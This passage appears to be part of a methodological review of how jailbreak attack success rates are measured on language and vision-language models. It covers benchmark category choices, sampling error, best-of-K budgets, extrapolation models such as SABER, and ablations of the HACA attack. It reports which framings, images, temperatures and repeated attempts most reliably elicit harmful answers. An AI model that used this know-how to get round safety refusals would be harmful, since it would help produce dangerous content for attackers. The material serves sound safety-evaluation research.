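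MM-SafetyBench has a similar problem on a larger scale. Five of its 13 scenarios are political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the key phrases in the advice questions are "typically not harmful", but include the questions because these fields lie outside an AI model's expertise. When they put the benchmark's questions to the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 as plain text, the attack success rates were 79 to 95% in these five scenarios and 3 to 26% in the other eight. Leaving out the five lowers the average success rate from 41.0% to 11.4%.

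Including the five scenarios also understates the attack's effect, because a rate that starts near 90% can't rise much. With the strongest type of image, the average over all 13 scenarios rose by 31 points, to 72.1%, while the average without those five rose by 44 points, to 55.6%.

Some later studies have dropped some of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) kept eight because even text-only models did poorly on the rest, and *Scenes as an Attack Surface* used eight categories, leaving out the advice and political ones. This seems sensible, but two studies can now report rates on MM-SafetyBench that differ by 30 points only because they used different scenarios.

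Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that jailbreak benchmarks include only content that most, if not all, developers consider harmful. Otherwise a model is penalised for behaviour that its developer chose to allow. They object, for instance, to questions in AdvBench about drugs that are illegal only in some jurisdictions. Their rule would make comparisons between developers fairer, but it would also exclude contested harms, such as some kinds of political persuasion, even though a regulator may care about them.

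### How category weights move the average

The mix of categories matters even if every request is a clear violation. Let $w_c$ be the share of requests that belong to category $c$, and $r_c$ the success rate within it. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \sum_c w_c\, r_c$$

Zhao and colleagues gave each of their seven categories a weight of one seventh. These are their results for GPT-5 on the requests in their original wording:

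| Category | Successes out of 50 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 0 | 0% |
| Malware | 0 | 0% |
| Physical harm | 0 | 0% |
| Fraud | 1 | 2% |
| Privacy violation | 3 | 6% |
| Illegal activities | 4 | 8% |
| Pornography | 19 | 38% |
| All seven | 27 of 350 | 7.71% |

Pornography accounts for 19 of the 27 successes. Without it the ASR would be 2.7%, and if it made up half of the test the ASR would be 20.3%. Depending on how the categories are weighted, the average can be anywhere from 0% to 38%. But ordinary changes to the mix of categories may have very little effect. For example, weighting the same seven categories by their number of questions in MM-SafetyBench gives an ASR of 7.1%.

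The choice of categories can also change which of two models looks safer. On plain requests, VLGuard, which had extra safety training, looks slightly safer than LLaVA-1.6, with an ASR of 30.0% against 33.4%. The whole difference comes from pornography, where the rates are 52% and 78%. On the other six categories together, VLGuard complied with 79 of 300 requests and LLaVA-1.6 with 78.

HACA's own result on GPT-5 is much less sensitive to how the categories are weighted. Its attack success rates in the seven categories range from 94% to 100%, so the average would be at least 94% under any weighting.

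A difference in attack success rates on SafeBench is not enough to conclude that GPT-5 guards against hate speech better than against pornography. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against this kind of comparison because nobody calibrates the difficulty of requests across categories, so the requests in one category may be much harder than those in another. GPT-5's developer may also permit some of the sexual content that SafeBench counts as harmful. The comparison would make sense if the requests in each category came from real users of a deployed system, since the rates would then describe how often the system misbehaves in practice.

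### MMJailBench: varying one thing at a time

Most multimodal benchmarks attach one wording and one picture to each harmful goal. If the model answers, a tester can't tell whether the goal, the wording or the picture made the difference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, separated these factors by testing every combination of them:

- 272 harmful goals in nine domains, which they assembled from earlier benchmarks and providers' policies;
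- six framings, such as an academic analysis, a story or a piece of code;
- five kinds of relevant image, such as a dangerous scene, an identity card or an authorization document;
- two carriers, meaning that the instruction arrives either as ordinary text or as text inside an image.

That makes 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 combinations. They ran all of them on 16 models and had GPT-5 score the 261,120 answers, after checking that its scores agreed closely with human experts' scores.

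Their ASR is the share of answers that succeeded, a rate per attempt. Averaged over the nine domains, it ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5's 2.17% isn't comparable with HACA's 97.71%, which is a rate per request, with ten attempts allowed at each.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same goals succeeded 91.43% of the time when framed as academic analysis and 0.66% of the time when the model had to play a system role. A benchmark that used only one of these framings would make the model look either almost defenceless or almost perfectly safe. Across the models, the story, structured and academic framings generally worked best.

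Images had a smaller effect, which depended on what they showed. The average rate was 34.77% without an image. A blank picture, random noise or a nature photo added at most 2.2 points, while the relevant images added between 8 and 13, with authorization documents adding the most. So the models seem to respond to the apparent legitimacy of the request more than to the presence of a picture. On Gemini 3 Flash, however, authorization documents had the lowest rate of the five kinds of image.

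Putting the instruction inside an image made attacks *less* successful on average, with 40.59% against 50.70% for plain text. One possible reason is that models misread the image. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated the rate without the answers in which the model had misunderstood its task:

$$\mathrm{CASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $N_{\text{mismatch}}$ is the number of misunderstandings. The gap shrinks only from 10.1 points to 8.6, so misunderstandings explain little of it.

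They call framing the dominant source of variation, but in their figures, the gap between the most and least successful harmful goals is larger than the gap between the most and least successful framings for 14 of the 16 models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gaps are 55.0 points for goals and 32.1 for framings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the extremes of 272 goals will tend to lie further apart than those of six framings, and each goal's rate comes from only 60 answers. But it suggests that choosing different goals could change a result substantially.

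A light version with 1,500 combinations keeps the full version's proportions of domains, framings, images and carriers. In 32 comparisons between the two versions, the rates differed by 0.79 points on average and by 3.53 at most, and the rankings were nearly identical. A tester can therefore use about a tenth of the queries with little loss of accuracy. The error could still matter for the safest models, since 3.53 points is more than GPT-5's rate. Because the light version is a sample of the full one, any bias in the 272 goals carries over to it.

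### Modality and language in human-rated tests

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) also compares text prompts with image prompts, using human annotators rather than an AI judge. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers at the data company Appen wrote 363 pairs of prompts. Each pair has a text-only version and a version with an image, both using the same attack strategy. Seventeen annotators rated the answers of four models for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced them.

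The text-only prompts succeeded 35% of the time and the multimodal ones 31%, although Van Doren and Ford had expected images to help the attacker. The overall figures conceal large differences between the models:

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 7% |
| Pixtral 12B | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 45% |

GPT-4o looks slightly safer than Qwen VL Plus on text and far safer with images. The overall four-point gap therefore depends on the four models tested, and a set with more models like Qwen VL Plus could have reversed it.

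*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren et al., 2026) reused the prompts on four newer models and added a professional translation into Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers, and any rating above 1, including "mildly harmful", counted as a successful attack. HACA required a rating of at least 4 from its judge. The difference between text and images had nearly vanished, with success rates of 26.0% for text and 24.4% for images. The overall rate was 27.8% in English and 22.6% in Spanish.

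Here too, the average does not show that the models' ranking changed. Pixtral Large fell from 50.5% in English to 32.0% in Spanish and GPT-5 fell from 18.1% to 11.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at about 11%. But Qwen Omni rose from 31.2% to 35.6%. The most vulnerable model was Pixtral Large in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish, so no single correction factor could turn the English ranking into the Spanish one.

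Ford and colleagues also found that role-play and other verbal tricks worked less well in Spanish than in English, while harmful images worked better. They think safety training mostly teaches models to respond to English rhetoric, and that images bypass this. If the Spanish-speaking raters had been more lenient or stricter overall, all the rates should have moved in the same direction, so the reversal is evidence against that explanation. But different people rated the two languages, and they may have judged particular kinds of answer differently. The translators also kept close to the English, so some tricks may have become less persuasive in Spanish. The researchers could access the models only through their public interfaces, so their explanation about training remains a hypothesis.

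Their statistical model also estimates that the odds of success varied more between prompts than between the four models, with a standard deviation across prompts of 1.74 on the log-odds scale. A prompt one standard deviation above the average therefore has $e^{1.74} \approx 5.7$ times the odds of success of an average prompt. If an average prompt succeeds 10% of the time, this one succeeds about 39% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation below the average succeeds about 2% of the time. Replacing some of the prompts could easily change the headline rate.

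### Sampling error

If requests differ this much, a rate from a short list will partly reflect the luck of the draw. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. It contains every underlying probability that a conventional test at the 5% level wouldn't reject, given the observed number of successes. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ requests, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

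The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, breaks down near 0% and 100%. For 0 successes in 50 it has no width at all, as if 50 refusals had proved that the model never fails. The Wilson interval behaves better there, which is useful because attack success rates are often extreme. Applied to the results for GPT-5, it gives:

| Result on GPT-5 | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
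| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HACA, all categories | 342 of 350 | 97.7% | 95.6% to 98.8% |
| HACA, malware only | 49 of 50 | 98.0% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| Plain requests, all categories | 27 of 350 | 7.7% | 5.4% to 11.0% |
| Plain requests, hate speech only | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Plain requests, pornography only | 19 of 50 | 38.0% | 25.9% to 51.8% |

The first two rates are almost equal, but the interval for 50 requests is three times as wide. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes about four times as many requests. The perfect score on hate speech is compatible with a true rate of one in fifteen. Zhao and colleagues compared their planner with random selection on 50 requests, but 50 successes against 47 was too close to show that the planner succeeds more often.

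According to Beyer and colleagues, common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and some studies use as few as 40 of them. In their example of 75 successes in 150, the 95% interval for the attack success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Studies rarely report such intervals. Researchers also pick different subsets, often without documenting how, so others have to rerun every earlier method to compare results. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each benchmark include a small fixed subset for development and that headline claims use the full set.

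Counting answers instead of requests can make a confidence interval far too narrow. MMJailBench has 16,320 answers per model, which would suggest a margin of error of less than one point either way for a rate near 50%. But those answers cover only 272 harmful goals, with 60 answers per goal. If a model always treated a given goal the same way, the 60 answers would provide no more information about other goals than one answer does, and the margin would be about six points. The real margin lies between these two figures, and estimating it requires an analysis that groups answers by goal.

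These intervals assume that the requests are independent random draws from a larger population. For SafeBench, the closest thing to such a population is the set of questions GPT-4 would write from the same topic descriptions. The interval of 95.6% to 98.8% applies to further questions of that kind, but it does not show whether they resemble what real attackers ask for.

It tells us nothing about harms that aren't on the list. SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench both leave out child abuse, for example, and Gong and colleagues give ethical reasons for doing so. Suppose a share $m$ of the harms that matter, by whatever weighting one prefers, falls outside the test. Then the overall probability of success is

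$$\alpha = (1-m)\,\alpha_{\text{in}} + m\,\alpha_{\text{out}}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{in}}$ is the probability for the harms in the test and $\alpha_{\text{out}}$ the probability for the rest, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Take $m = 20\%$ and set sampling error aside. HACA's 97.7% then becomes a range from 78% to 98%, which is still alarming throughout. GPT-5's 7.7% on plain requests becomes a range from 6% to 26%, and adding more requests from the same seven categories wouldn't narrow it.

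## How the number of attempts changes the rate

HACA's attack success rate of 97.71% on GPT-5 is a *best-of-K rate*, meaning the share of requests for which at least one of $K$ attempts succeeded. Here $K$ was ten. A *one-shot rate* is measured with a single attempt per request. The two rates can differ greatly for the same attack on the same model.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose every attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $K$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

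$$P_K = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 392 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 59.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 99.99% | about 100% |

An attack that works on 1% of tries is nearly useless to someone who tries once. Someone who tries 90 times has about a 60% chance of at least one success, and the chance rises to about 98% with 392 tries.

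The formula applies to a single request, but a model's one-shot rate is an average over requests, so putting that rate into the formula doesn't generally give the best-of-K rate. With a one-shot rate of 20% and 49 attempts per request, practically all requests will succeed if each has a 20% chance per attempt, but the best-of-49 rate is still 20% if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. Real tests fall in between. Because the curve of $P_K$ against $p$ flattens as $p$ rises, variation between requests can only lower the average, so the formula gives an upper bound on the best-of-K rate.

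The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) says this requires randomness either in how the attacker words the request or in the target or its defences. It recommends checking this by counting the distinct answers per request and dividing by the number of attempts, $K$. A result near 1 means the attempts differed. At temperature zero the result should be near $1/K$, but commercial services don't always repeat the same answer. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature zero. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

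### The best of 392 answers against a single answer

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a ranking published by Huang and colleagues compares a best-of-K rate with a one-shot rate. Huang and colleagues introduced an attack, Generation Exploitation, that keeps the request fixed and varies the decoding settings, which control how the model picks its next word. They sampled eight answers with each of 49 settings, for 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a judge decided whether it was a success.

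Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat. An older attack called GCG, which uses optimisation to find a string of characters to add to the request, had an ASR of 31%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective. But it had 392 attempts at each request, while GCG had one, because they tested only the final string from its 500 optimisation steps and generated a single answer. By the formula, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt is nearly certain to succeed at least once in 392 attempts. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using strings from different optimisation steps. Generation Exploitation might still have had the higher ASR, but we can't tell from these results.

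Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the decoding settings mattered. They added two higher temperatures and sampled 49 answers to each of the same 100 requests at every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, which partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that some settings make models more vulnerable. But the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

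The explanation is that a higher temperature spreads the chances more widely over the requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance to a small one. Here is a made-up example with five requests:

| | Request A | Requests B to E | One-shot rate | Best-of-49 rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low temperature | 60% | 0% each | 12% | 20% |
| High temperature | 48% | 3% each | 12% | 82% |

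Request A succeeds within 49 attempts at both temperatures, so its lower chance per attempt doesn't hinder the attacker. Each of the other four now has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A user who asks once is equally likely to get a harmful answer at both temperatures, but a persistent attacker is much more likely to get one at the higher temperature.

The names of the rates don't make such differences clear. Some papers call the best-of-K rate "Top-1", while the paper on the GPTFuzzer attack uses it for the ASR of its single most successful prompt template.

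### Repeating the request unchanged

If extra attempts can raise the ASR this much, some jailbreaks may owe most of their success to them. The natural control is to send the original request without a jailbreak, with as many attempts as the jailbreak gets. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which allowed about 50 attempts per request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, sending each request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0 gave an ASR of 83%. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

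They used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. It's also unclear how much of the increase over the published one-shot baseline of 31% came from repetition, because the judge had changed and the temperature of 2.0 was unusually high. Many of the requests break no rule, which inflates the 83%. Even so, a best-of-50 rate below 60% does not show that a jailbreak works any better than repeating the request.

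Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 AdvBench requests, which are more plainly harmful. They kept Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. With one attempt per request, none of the 50 succeeded. With 100 attempts per request, the ASR was 50%, as scored by a judge model with a detailed rubric. One of the researchers also read answers and informally estimated the ASR at roughly 42%.

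A request with a 0.7% chance of succeeding per attempt has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If all 50 requests had that chance, a test that tried each one once would find no successes about 70% of the time. A model that refuses all 50 requests in such a test may therefore still answer many of them if someone repeats them.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without eliminating them. They add that some of the extra successes may instead be incoherent answers that the judge wrongly counted as successes over so many attempts.

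They recommend reporting two baselines, one with a single attempt and one with the same budget and settings as the attack. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-5, the plain requests, FigStep and QR-Attack appear to have had one attempt each, while the other methods had up to ten. The formula gives ceilings for what those three could have reached with ten independent attempts:

| Method on GPT-5 | Reported ASR | Ceiling with ten attempts |
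| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 7.71% | 55% |
| FigStep | 5.71% | 44% |
| QR-Attack | 2.57% | 23% |

HACA's 97.71% is well above all three ceilings, so its lead can't be due to the number of attempts alone. But SI-Attack's 15.71% with ten attempts doesn't show that it is a better attack than FigStep, or even than repeating the plain request.

### HACA's rate per attempt

Zhao and colleagues don't report how often a single HACA attempt succeeds, but it can be calculated from a table in their appendix. For each of the 30 strategies, the table gives the number of attempts on GPT-5 that used the strategy and the share that succeeded. Every attempt uses one strategy from each of the six slots, so the counts within a slot should add up to the total number of attempts, and in all six slots they add up to 947. Multiplying each count by its success rate and adding the results within a slot gives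 492 successes for every slot. The rate per attempt is therefore 492 / 947, or 52%, about half the rate per request.

These totals are too large for the 350 requests in the main test, which took an average of 1.90 attempts each, or about 665 in all. They would fit the full SafeBench set of 500 requests, with 1.89 attempts per request and an ASR of 98.4%. The 492 successes are also 150 more than the 342 in the main test, as we would expect if HACA had succeeded on every request in the three categories that the main test left out. Zhao and colleagues don't say which requests the table covers, so this is a guess.

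The 52% is a rate per attempt, which differs from the one-shot rate because the software stops working on a request once it succeeds. An easy request contributes one attempt to the total and a hard one contributes up to ten. In a test with one request that always succeeds and one that never does, the software would make eleven attempts and succeed once, so the rate per attempt would be 9% even though the one-shot rate is 50%. HACA's first attempts therefore probably succeeded more than 52% of the time, unless the planner learns from its failures and does better on later attempts.

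Some requests were also much harder than others. If every attempt had a 52% chance of success, all ten would fail on about one request in 1,500. In the main test, all ten failed on 8 of 350 requests. Bad luck alone therefore doesn't explain HACA's few failures, and an eleventh attempt on those eight requests would probably have had less than a 52% chance of success.

At ten attempts, HACA's ASR is so close to 100% that it can no longer distinguish a good attack from a better one. HACA's planner barely beat a random choice of strategies on ASR, but it needed an average of only 1.90 attempts per request, compared with 3.24 for random choice. The success rates per attempt were therefore about 53% and 29%.

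Average attempt counts are useful only if they include failed requests, and it's doubtful that all of Zhao and colleagues' averages do. HADES failed on about 66% of requests on GPT-5. If each of those requests used all ten attempts, the average would be at least 6.9, but Zhao and colleagues report 5.64. IDEATOR's average of 3.82 is too low for the same reason. Either these searches sometimes stopped early or the averages leave out failed requests, which would make the weaker attacks seem to need fewer attempts than they did.

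A graph of the ASR at every budget would avoid most of these problems, and it needs no new experiments. For a search that stops at the first success, the tester only has to count the requests solved by attempt 1, attempt 2 and so on. If the software instead makes a fixed number $M$ of independent attempts on each request and $c$ of them succeed, the chance that a random selection of $K$ attempts includes a success is

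$$1 - \binom{M-c}{K} \bigg/ \binom{M}{K}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose $K$ attempts from the failures alone, divided by the number of ways to choose $K$ from all the attempts. If one of ten attempts at a request succeeds, the best-of-5 rate for that request is 50%. Averaging these rates over requests gives the ASR for any budget up to $M$.

### Rankings that reverse with the budget

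Nguyen and colleagues varied the budgets of two attacks on the model Vicuna 7B, using the same 50 requests and the same judge. *DeepInception* places the request inside a science-fiction story. *Rewriting* has the target model rephrase the request over several rounds, each building on the last.

| | Original test | ASR | Revised test | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepInception | 1 answer | 32% | 5 answers | 66% |
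| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. With only 50 requests, the margins of error are wide, but the 95% intervals for the two attacks don't overlap in either test. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version once, so they don't know how much the rates vary between runs.

For DeepInception, only the number of answers changed, so that change caused the rise from 32% to 66%. If every request had a 32% chance of success per answer, the formula would give 85%. The lower observed rate again suggests that the requests differed in difficulty.

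The result for rewriting is harder to interpret because the maximum number of answers fell from 25 to 5 and the number of separate searches also fell, from five to one. A search that starts with an unpromising version of the request may spend all five rounds improving it, whereas five searches have five chances of a good start. The fall from 64% to 16% could come from having fewer answers, fewer starting points or both. Separating the effects would have required further tests, such as five searches of one round each, which would keep all five starting points but allow only five answers. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the ranking depends on the setup. Even with equal numbers of answers, rewriting takes more computation because it also uses the model to write and check each new version.

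Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a cleaner reversal in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, varying only the number of attempts. ADV-LLM uses a model trained to write text that can be added to a request, while text augmentation scrambles letters and capitalisation at random. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR with one attempt, but text augmentation had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, text augmentation had an ASR of 92.6% and ADV-LLM had 75.2%.

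ADV-LLM seems to work very well on some requests and hardly at all on others, so it succeeds on few new requests after the first few attempts. Text augmentation has a low chance of success on each attempt, but that chance varies less between requests, and it keeps succeeding on new ones. Which attack is more effective depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

### Predicting the rate at larger budgets

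Making 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive, especially with a commercial model. Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, predicts the ASR at a large budget from a smaller test. It treats each request as having its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to

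$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

The smaller the parameter $\alpha$ (not the attack success probability, which had the same symbol earlier), the more requests have almost no chance of success. The average chance of success, which is also the one-shot rate, is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

A request with chance $p$ survives $K$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^K$. To find the share of requests that remain unbroken, one averages this over the distribution. The factor $(1-p)^K$ has the same form as the second factor in the density, so multiplying them simply turns $\beta$ into $\beta+K$. The result is

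$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+K)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

where $B$ is the constant that makes the density add up to 1, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The approximation is good once $K$ reaches about 20. Roughly speaking, the requests that survive $K$ attempts are those with a chance below $1/K$, and the share of such requests shrinks in proportion to $K^{-\alpha}$.

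So each doubling of the budget multiplies the unbroken share by $2^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, it halves, and with $\alpha = 0.4$, it falls by about a quarter. (In one passage Feng and colleagues write that a small $\alpha$ means rapid growth in risk, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

If a test has already measured the ASR at a smaller budget $k$, dividing the formula for $K$ by the formula for $k$ removes the constant in front. This gives what they call the anchored estimate:

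$$\mathrm{ASR}_K \approx 1 - (1-\mathrm{ASR}_k)\left(\frac{k}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose an attack breaks 40% of requests within 100 attempts, leaving 60% unbroken, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. Increasing the attempts to 1,000 multiplies the unbroken share by $0.1^{0.4} \approx 0.40$, which leaves 24%, so the predicted ASR is about 76%. At 10,000 attempts it would be about 90%. By the same formula, reaching 95% would take about 50,000 attempts.

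The value of $\alpha$ comes from the same small test. The software counts the successes for each request and finds the distribution that best fits the counts. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success frequency as its true chance, predicts too few successes because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% probability of no successes in 100 attempts, but a 99% probability of at least one in 1,000.

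Feng and colleagues tested SABER with three attacks, two target models and two judges, on 159 requests from HarmBench. For each of the twelve combinations, they sampled 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR at 1,000 attempts, then predicted that rate from 100 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. Their introduction gives 1.25 points, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the errors in the results table.

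Five of the twelve true ASRs were above 98%, where large errors are unlikely. The average error for the other seven was 2.3 points. The largest was 6.05 points, for text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low and two were too high. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for someone deciding whether a model is safe enough.

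SABER rests on several assumptions:

- **The attempts are independent and each request's chance stays fixed.** This suits attacks that make random variations, but not a search that learns from its failures, as IDEATOR does.
- **The chances follow a Beta distribution.** In a statistical check, nine of the twelve combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed.
- **Every request will eventually succeed.** Under a Beta distribution the ASR approaches 100% as the budget grows. If a filter blocks a share $\pi$ of requests every time, the ASR can't exceed $1-\pi$. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula with this limit.
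- **The setup stays the same.** The value of $\alpha$ belongs to one combination of attack, target, judge and requests. Against Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, ADV-LLM had an $\alpha$ of 1.44 with one judge and 1.01 with the other.

They also used only text, so nobody should assume the same accuracy for attacks with images.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the Beta distribution and instead models the chances as log-normal, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution, so the unbroken share falls faster and faster compared with SABER's prediction, as if $\alpha$ were slowly increasing with the budget. Biroli fitted the model to tests with up to 100 variations per request and reports that it also predicts the results for 10,000.

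This would explain why most of SABER's errors were underestimates, though there are other possible explanations. Biroli's main experiments used small open models and added random noise to the target's internal representation of the input, which an outside attacker can't do. A second set of experiments with random changes to characters supported the same structure. SABER's errors are known and mostly small for a tenfold extrapolation, but the choice of distribution matters more for a hundredfold one, and a prediction of 90% at 10,000 attempts could be too low.

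### Counting only attacks that succeed every time

Monteuuis and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, think the usual ASR gives attacks too much credit. They propose counting a success only if all of $m$ repeated evaluations come out as harmful. With independent evaluations, each harmful with probability $p$, this has a probability of $p^m$. The two rules give very different pictures of the same attack:

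| Chance each time | At least 1 of 10 succeeds | All 10 succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | about 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | about 100% | 35% |
| 99% | about 100% | 90% |

More repeats raise the best-of-K rate and lower the all-succeed rate. Over ten independent attempts, an attack that works half the time has a best-of-K rate of about 99.9% and an all-succeed rate of about 0.1%.

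They tested four attacks on five open models, using two versions of Llama Guard 3 as judges. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven configurations. For example, an attack called PAIR fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same. Each run seems to have used only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict moves its rate by ten points. (An appendix gives 1,000 prompts for the confidence intervals, which doesn't agree with this.)

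These results mainly reflect the judge's consistency, although the paper presents the rule as a test of whether a jailbreak works consistently. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, ten evaluations gave the same ASR as one. For the Crescendo attack, the ten-evaluation ASR was 86% at that setting and 32% at a judge temperature of 1.0. The judge was probably scoring the same answer each time. If the target had generated a new answer for each evaluation, some would presumably have been refusals, and the rate would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge.

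A stricter count is not necessarily more accurate. If a judge correctly flags a harmful answer 95% of the time, independently on each reading, it will flag that answer ten times in a row only about 60% of the time, so a rule that requires all ten would miss about 40% of the real successes. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes the random variation without extra computation, but the judge can still make the same error on every reading.

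If the target does generate a new answer each time, the all-succeed rule measures how reliably a prompt works, which the best-of-K rate can't. A person who wants one set of harmful instructions can discard nine refusals and keep the tenth answer, so the best-of-K rate describes that threat better. Someone who publishes a jailbreak for others to use, or builds it into an automated service, needs it to work nearly every time. Attackers can also select for reliability. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the search to accept a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, the ASR under the ten-evaluation rule rose by 12 to 30 points.

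## How combining strategies changes the rate

An attacker can combine strategies in a single attempt, as HACA does with six, or use them in separate attempts and count a request as broken if any one works. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried both in *Jailbroken*. Attacks that stacked several simple tricks were far more effective than the tricks alone, though the complex ones didn't work on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. With separate attempts, the success rate across all their jailbreaks was close to 100%. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, but for each request some other attack got through.

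### Removing parts of HACA

Zhao and colleagues tested HACA with parts removed (ablations) to see what each part contributes. They used GPT-5 and the 50 SafeBench requests about illegal activities. The last column of the table shows successes divided by attempts.

| Strategies in each attempt | Successes out of 50 | ASR | Average attempts | Successes per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 8% | not reported | – |
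| Structural layer | 43 | 86% | 4.41 | 20% |
| Structural and semantic layers | 49 | 98% | 2.38 | 41% |
| Image strategies only | 12 | 24% | 8.70 | 3% |
| Text strategies only | 47 | 94% | 2.42 | 39% |
| All six slots, chosen at random | 47 | 94% | 3.24 | 29% |
| All six slots, chosen by the planner | 50 | 100% | 1.90 | 53% |

The plain requests in the first row appear to have had one attempt each, while every other row allowed up to ten. With ten attempts, the plain requests' success rate could have been as high as about 57%. The structural layer's 86% is well above that, but the image strategies' 24% is below it, so these results don't show that the image strategies do better than repeating the plain request. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low rate to the text still containing the harmful request, which GPT-5's outer guardrail easily filters.

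The differences near the top of the table are tiny. All the versions faced the same 50 requests, so the only informative requests are those on which two versions disagree. The planner succeeded on all 50 and random choice on 47, which leaves three disagreements, all in the planner's favour. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, and all three would point in the same direction with probability

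$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.25$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this one-sided a quarter of the time. The same calculation applies to the comparison of text strategies alone with text and images together. The syntactic layer's contribution comes from a single request. The semantic layer raised the count from 43 to 49, which gives $p$ = 0.03 if the one remaining failure was also a failure before and $p$ = 0.07 if it was not. Zhao and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the layers complement each other, but only the larger increases support that conclusion.

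They also seem to have run each version once. When Monteuuis and colleagues repeated their attacks with five random seeds, the ASR varied by up to 20 points in most configurations, though each run used only ten prompts. They recommend averaging over at least three seeds.

The planner does seem to help, but this shows up in the number of attempts. With a budget of ten, both versions are so close to 100% that the ASR has little room to show the difference, which is called a ceiling effect. The averages of 3.24 and 1.90 attempts differ by roughly three standard errors, assuming independent attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. (Zhao and colleagues also give 1.90 as the average for all 350 requests. That may be a coincidence, or one of the two figures may have been copied from the other.)

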